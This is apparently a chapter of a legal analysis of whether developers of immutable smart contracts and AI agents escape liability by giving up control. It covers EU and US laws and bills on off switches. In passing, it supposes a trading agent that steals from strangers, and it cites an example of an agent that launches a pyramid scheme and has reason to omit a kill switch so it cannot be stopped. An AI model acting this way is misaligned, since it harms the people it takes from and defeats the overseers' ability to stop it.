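In the English case *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan*, Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had deprived it of the private keys to a large amount of bitcoin. It sued developers who worked on bitcoin's software, arguing that they had a duty to write a patch that would restore its access to the coins. It said they owed bitcoin owners fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that trustees owe to the people whose property they look after.

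The judge rejected the claim without a trial, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in February 2023. Schwinger writes that the two sides disagreed about how decentralized bitcoin was. Tulip Trading alleged that the developers controlled the software, could update it and made discretionary decisions about it. The court held that these allegations deserved a trial, but acknowledged that accepting them would require "a significant development of the common law on fiduciary duties".

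In March 2024 an English judge in a separate case rejected Wright's claim to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of bitcoin. Tulip Trading dropped its case the following month, before trial, so no court decided whether the developers owed the duty. The Court of Appeal's ruling shows only that the argument was not hopeless.

Even if a later court accepted the argument, it would depend on the developers' power to change the code. It could apply to a developer who still held an admin key and ignored a victim's request for help, but not to the developer in version C, who cannot change the code.

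### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that software is a product, including AI systems, whether people download them or use them online. It covers products placed on the EU market, or first put into service there, after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by their defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim may only have to show that this is likely.

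A directive takes effect through national laws. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private developer.

The directive may not help the stranger much, because it covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally, but not pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The stranger could, oddly, recover the value of the cryptocurrency if the agent destroyed the only copy of their private key, because the loss would result from lost data, but might get nothing if the agent took the cryptocurrency. Companies cannot claim under the directive,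 so Hugging Face could not have used it.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed concern about harm during testing, before a product is on the market.

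### How the directive treats control and later defects

The directive defines "manufacturer's control" broadly. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or changes part of the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, even if it never does.

Control matters because a manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a developer who keeps an admin key and leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may have to pay for the resulting damage. In version A, the website could count as a connected service, so the developer could be liable for a defect that appeared there later.

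A developer who destroys the keys regains the defence, but it may be of little use. If an agent's weights are frozen, its tendency to steal was already there at launch. An agent that keeps learning might acquire the tendency later, but the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A court would probably treat that ability as a defect that existed at launch.

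Giving up control helps the developer more with another defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. That knowledge is assessed over a period that includes the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer who destroys the keys at launch can therefore rely on what was knowable then, but keeping them for ten years may mean having to keep up with ten years of research. Member states may restrict this defence. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would find it difficult to use for an agent that breaks into accounts.

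The directive also does not let a manufacturer owe the victim less because someone else contributed to the harm, such as a thief who exploited a flaw in a defective agent.

### The open-source exception and the time limit

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository is not commercial by itself, but supplying it for a price is. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that builds the free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

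A hobbyist in version B would probably qualify for the exception, but a company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services might not. It is also unclear whether every open-weight model counts as open-source software. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and many do not publish their training code.

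The directive fits version C better than American product liability law does, because it covers products that a manufacturer makes for its own use and puts into service without selling. But the first use must be part of a commercial activity, and a developer who gives an agent money and keeps no share of its profits could argue that the agent's first use was not commercial.

Even a valid claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market or into service, unless the victim has already sued. A substantial modification can start a new period, but nobody can modify a frozen agent. If it injured someone in its eleventh year, that person would usually have no claim under the directive. Member states may set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate victims who cannot recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company no longer exists.

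## Whether giving up control ends liability

Developers of immutable code often argue that they cannot be liable for what it does because they cannot stop it. Kistner was counting on this argument when he and Bean handed bZx to its token holders, and Pertsev argued much the same in the Netherlands. If the argument is right, the developer of an AI agent can escape most claims by destroying the keys that control it.

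### The no-control argument

The argument starts from the fair-minded idea that people should answer only for what was in their power:

1. A person is liable for a harm only if they had the power to prevent it.
2. The developer of an immutable system has no power to prevent the harm it causes.
3. The developer is therefore not liable for that harm.

The conclusion follows only if both premises refer to power at the same time. If they mean power at the moment of the harm, premise 2 is usually true, but premise 1 is false. The Brineys were not in their farmhouse when the shotgun fired, and they still had to pay damages. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court upheld a charge against a driver who had killed four children while unconscious from an epileptic seizure. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive. Decina's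 case was criminal, and courts are usually slower to blame people for what they could not help in criminal cases.

Now suppose the premises refer to power at any time, including before launch. Premise 1 becomes much more plausible, since even the keeper of an escaped tiger could have chosen not to keep it. But premise 2 is false, because the developer could have built in a way to stop the system or decided not to release it.

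A developer who took proper care before launch and could do nothing afterwards has a good defence to a negligence claim, because the developer was never careless. The defence depends on the careful release, since loss of control shows only that the developer did nothing wrong later. The defence also fails against strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

Premise 2 can also fail on the facts. Nobody could change the rules of Suzuki's agent, but Suzuki could still switch it off. A developer who relies on this argument has to show that there is no way left to stop the system, whether through the website, the server or any secret left over from the setup.

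### Duties that end with control

Losing control ends some duties. A developer without a key cannot repair the code, recall it or cut off a thief after an official notice, and courts do not normally punish people for failing to do the impossible. But giving up the key is a separate act, which a court can judge like any other. Similarly, people would blame a landlord for throwing away the only key to a fire exit, not for failing to unlock the door during a fire.

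American courts have dealt with people who put money beyond their own reach. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), Stephan Lawrence had moved about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing an arbitration worth about $20 million. When a bankruptcy court ordered him to hand over the money, he said he no longer controlled it. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his jailing for contempt. It did not believe him, and added that being unable to hand over the money would be no defence if he had caused that inability himself.

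A developer who destroys a key after a victim complains, or while expecting a court order, would be in a similar position. The comparison is weaker for version C of the trading agent, in which the developer destroys the keys at launch, before anyone has a complaint. Jailing that developer would also serve little purpose, because this kind of jailing is meant to make people comply, and the developer cannot comply.

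### Why the developer gave up control

Suppose three developers each wrote code for an agent that took a stranger's money. The first had destroyed the keys that controlled her agent so that she would be unable to obey a regulator's orders. The second had destroyed his because he feared that a thief would steal them and empty his users' accounts. The third had written a trading library that someone else built into an agent, and never had any keys.

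Negligence law would treat the first two more alike than they might expect. It compares what a person did with what a reasonable person would have done, so intentions do not determine whether a release was careless. Motive matters more when a claim requires intent, or when a court is considering punitive damages. A statement like Kistner's, that regulators would find there was nothing the founders could do, would be valuable evidence for a prosecutor.

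Developers often have mixed motives for giving up control, and any developer who wants to avoid regulators can claim to be protecting users. The alternatives a developer considered are better evidence of motive than that claim. A developer worried about theft could have kept a key that can only stop the agent, divided the key among several people, or destroyed it only after a trial period. A developer who rejected all of these without a reason was probably not trying mainly to protect users.

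The library's author has the strongest defence, because she never had control of the agent to give up. A claim against her would have to be about publishing the library, and whoever built the agent made the more important choices. This defence does not cover a developer who launches an agent designed without keys, even though he never held a key either, because he chose not to make one.

### The incentive to remove the off switch

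If liability depended on retained control, developers would have a reason to give up control, including safeguards like the shutdown mechanism in the earlier example. That mechanism cost $50,000 and cut the trading agent's expected losses from $200,000 to $40,000.

Suppose the law makes developers pay for all losses, but only if they can stop the agent. Including the mechanism costs the developer $50,000 plus $40,000 in expected damages, or $90,000. Leaving it out costs the developer nothing, and strangers bear all of the $200,000. Even if the mechanism were free, the developer would save $40,000 by omitting it.

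A rule that holds both developers liable reverses the result, because leaving the mechanism out now costs $200,000 and including it costs $90,000. But keeping a key may bring continuing duties, such as registering with a regulator, answering complaints and repairing flaws. If those duties cost more than $110,000 over the agent's life, the developer would again do better without the key. The law can reduce this problem by imposing few duties on a developer whose key can only stop the agent.

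Requiring developers to keep full control would expose users to danger, which is a good reason not to punish every developer who gives it up. Whoever holds a key can abuse it, lose it to a thief (as happened at bZx), or come under pressure from a government. Tyler Almeida's donation to Ukraine through Tornado Cash depended on a service that nobody could order to identify him.

Most of those dangers come from keys that can rewrite code or move money. A key that can only stop a program is safer, but it can still be used for censorship, since its holder could halt a payment service during a protest. Letting users withdraw their money while the service is stopped would help, but they still couldn't make payments through it.

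These arguments for immutability are weaker for AI agents than for smart contracts, because freezing an agent does not make its decisions predictable. Freezing it protects the user from a developer who turns dishonest, but not from harmful decisions by the agent itself.

### The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act

The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act (BRCA) would write the no-control argument into American law for one kind of regulation. Representatives Tom Emmer and Darren Soto introduced the first version in 2018, according to Coin Center's *The BRCA is ready to become law*. In January 2026, Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a new version, the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*.

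The bill would protect a "non-controlling developer or provider", meaning someone who, in the regular course of operations, has neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to carry out transactions with users' assets without anyone else's approval. Such a person would not count as a money transmitter or have to register under similar rules merely for publishing software, helping customers hold their own assets or providing infrastructure. The bill would not affect ordinary negligence and product liability claims, so it would not stop a theft victim from suing.

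The earlier House version, the US Congress' *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act*, was broader and also protected against classification as a financial institution or any other status that requires a licence or registration. Critics objected that some regulated businesses, such as securities brokers, must check their customers even if they never hold customers' assets. Coin Center accepted the narrower version, reasoning that a broker should not escape those duties by moving to a blockchain.

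Another House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would narrow section 1960, the money transmitting offence in Storm's case. Baker McKenzie's *The Code Is Not a Crime Moment* (2026) explains that this bill too would exclude developers who do not control users' funds. The bill had reached the House Judiciary Committee by February 2026.

### Two tests of control in the CLARITY Act

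Supporters of the BRCA put it into the CLARITY Act, a much larger cryptocurrency regulation bill. The July 2026 text of the US Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* adds an exception that would still let prosecutors use section 1960(b)(1)(C) against someone who acts with "specific intent" to transfer, for another person, funds known to be criminal. Storm was convicted of conspiring to violate that provision. Under the new wording, proving that he kept a service running while knowing that thieves used it would probably not be enough to convict him.

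The CLARITY Act uses a different test of control for trading protocols: a protocol is not truly decentralized if a person, or a group acting in concert, has authority to "control or materially alter" how it works, or to restrict or censor its use. Whoever controls it may have to comply with securities and anti-money-laundering rules. According to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026), a September revision would also have required such protocols to register with the CFTC.

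The two tests can give different results. Suppose five independent developers share an upgrade key that any three of them can use together. None of the five can move users' money alone, so each could claim to be non-controlling under the BRCA. Under the trading test, they would likely count as a group acting in concert.

The trading test also creates the incentive problem, because the power to restrict a protocol's use counts as control. A developer who keeps a pause key could face regulation that a developer who destroys it would avoid. The drafters partly addressed this: membership of a security council, a group that responds to emergencies, does not by itself amount to control, and a DAO does not count as a group acting in concert merely because it operates. Developers could therefore hand the pause key to a council or a DAO, which seems better than keeping it themselves or destroying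 it.

Coin Center describes the bill's two parts as a bargain in which poorly decentralized services accept more duties and developers who do not control customers' money get clear protection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the developer protections but criticizes the bill for expanding financial surveillance.

### The Senate vote of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the CLARITY Act, which needed 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on developers. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents considered the bill too lenient on the industry as a whole, and The Block describes an unresolved dispute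 over President Trump's cryptocurrency wealth.

The vote was procedural, so the bill was still pending in October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It and the separate developer bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considers the CLARITY Act unlikely to pass by then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill. For now, developers without control can rely only on policies that the Justice Department and the regulators can revoke.

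### Laws and proposals that require an off switch

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act restricts giving up control in one narrow area, smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. It applies to businesses that sell applications using such contracts and to people who deploy them for others. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that these contracts must have a way to end or interrupt their operation safely, as well as access controls and archived records. A contract that nobody can switch off therefore does not comply, but one whose code nobody can change could still comply if its author had included a stop function from the start.

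The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion, arguing that the article is unworkable. The package was still a proposal in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the article stays in force unless the EU adopts the change.

Proposals for regulating AI have focused on systems that somebody still controls. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. But the duty would have covered only copies the developer controlled, so a developer that published a model's weights would not have had to be able to shut down other people's copies. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar mechanism once those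 rules take effect, but a trading agent is probably not high-risk under the Act.

Marino and Juels propose putting kill switches in smart contracts. In their example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If the agent is also decentralized, there may be no way to take down the agent or the contract. A kill switch would help only if the agent included it in the contract, and an agent trying to keep its scheme running has a reason not to. Marino and Juels also propose testing whether agents can use blockchains and adding safeguards before giving them access, neither of which depends on the agent's cooperation.

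Congress is considering bills that would apply before or after a release and would not necessarily require a switch. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a release is one of the few remedies that would work against version C, because it applies while the developer still has control. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, proposed in the House by Representative Lori Trahan, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

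### What the AI LEAD Act would ask of developers

The most detailed federal proposal is the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. A developer could be liable in four ways:

- by failing to take reasonable care in the design;
- by failing to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings;
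- by breaking an express promise about the system;
- by releasing it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even after taking all possible care.

To prove a defective design, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not require an off switch or, according to its sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, prescribe particular steps in development. But a victim could present a design with an off switch as the reasonable alternative.

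Several of the bill's provisions would help the stranger whose money the trading agent took. The bill covers financial injury, which the EU's product liability directive generally does not. It defines a system's design to include unexpected behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that the tendency to steal was never part of the design. A victim would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill sets no separate deadline running from the agent's release, so the developer could still be sued over harm the agent causes more than ten years after release.

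Developers who publish weights for free would face a greater risk of liability under this bill than under the EU directive, because the bill has no exception for open-source software. They would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. If a victim cannot sue the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer may have to pay instead. That would help victims of version B, where the deployer may be easier to find than the person who published the weights.

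The bill fits version C less well. Its definition of a developer includes people who make a system for their own use, but its tests for defects refer to "sale or distribution", and the developer in version C didn't sell the agent or give it to anyone. A court could treat launching an agent on a public network as distributing it, but Congress could settle the matter by adding the word "launch".

The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and it too will expire in January.

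### What each text means by control

These texts use control for different purposes, so a developer could have it under one and lack it under another.

| Text | What counts as control | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA | Being able to carry out transactions with users' assets without anyone's approval | Those without it are not money transmitters |
| CLARITY Act, trading protocols | Authority, alone or in concert, to alter a protocol or restrict its use | Those with it may have to follow financial regulations |
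| Data Act, Article 36 | No definition, but a way to stop the contract must exist | Sellers and deployers must provide it |
| AI LEAD Act | No definition | What the developer should have known is judged when the product leaves the developer's control |
| EU product liability directive | Includes being able to supply updates | Those with it can be liable for later defects |

The AI LEAD Act is the only one of the American texts written for AI. Under the Act, a developer who gives up control is still liable for the design, but has to warn only about risks that were foreseeable when it gave up control. This creates a small incentive problem, because a developer can limit its duty to warn by giving up control early.

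The CLARITY Act's trading test would probably not apply to the trading agent. It covers protocols that follow a "predetermined and non-discretionary" rule and do not rely on anyone but the user to hold the assets. An agent that chooses its own trades does not follow such a rule. Its developer would therefore avoid the duties in that part of the bill, but would not get the benefit of being decentralized. Article 36 would not apply unless the agent used a smart contract to carry out a data-sharing agreement.

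The BRCA is the hardest to apply. Its drafters assumed that if the developer cannot spend users' money, only the users can. That is true of a wallet app and nearly true of a Tornado Cash pool, which pays out only to someone with a valid note, but not of an agent that holds customers' money in its own wallet and decides what to do with it. In version A, the developer cannot make the agent send a payment, and the customers cannot stop it from sending one.

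If a court treated the agent as the developer's tool, the developer would have the agent's power over the money, and the BRCA would not protect the developer. If the court looked only at what the developer could personally do, the developer would be non-controlling. A developer could then launch an agent that can spend customers' money without their approval, run its website and collect its fees, and still not be a money transmitter. Congress could prevent this by limiting the protection to software that moves assets only on a user's specific instructions.
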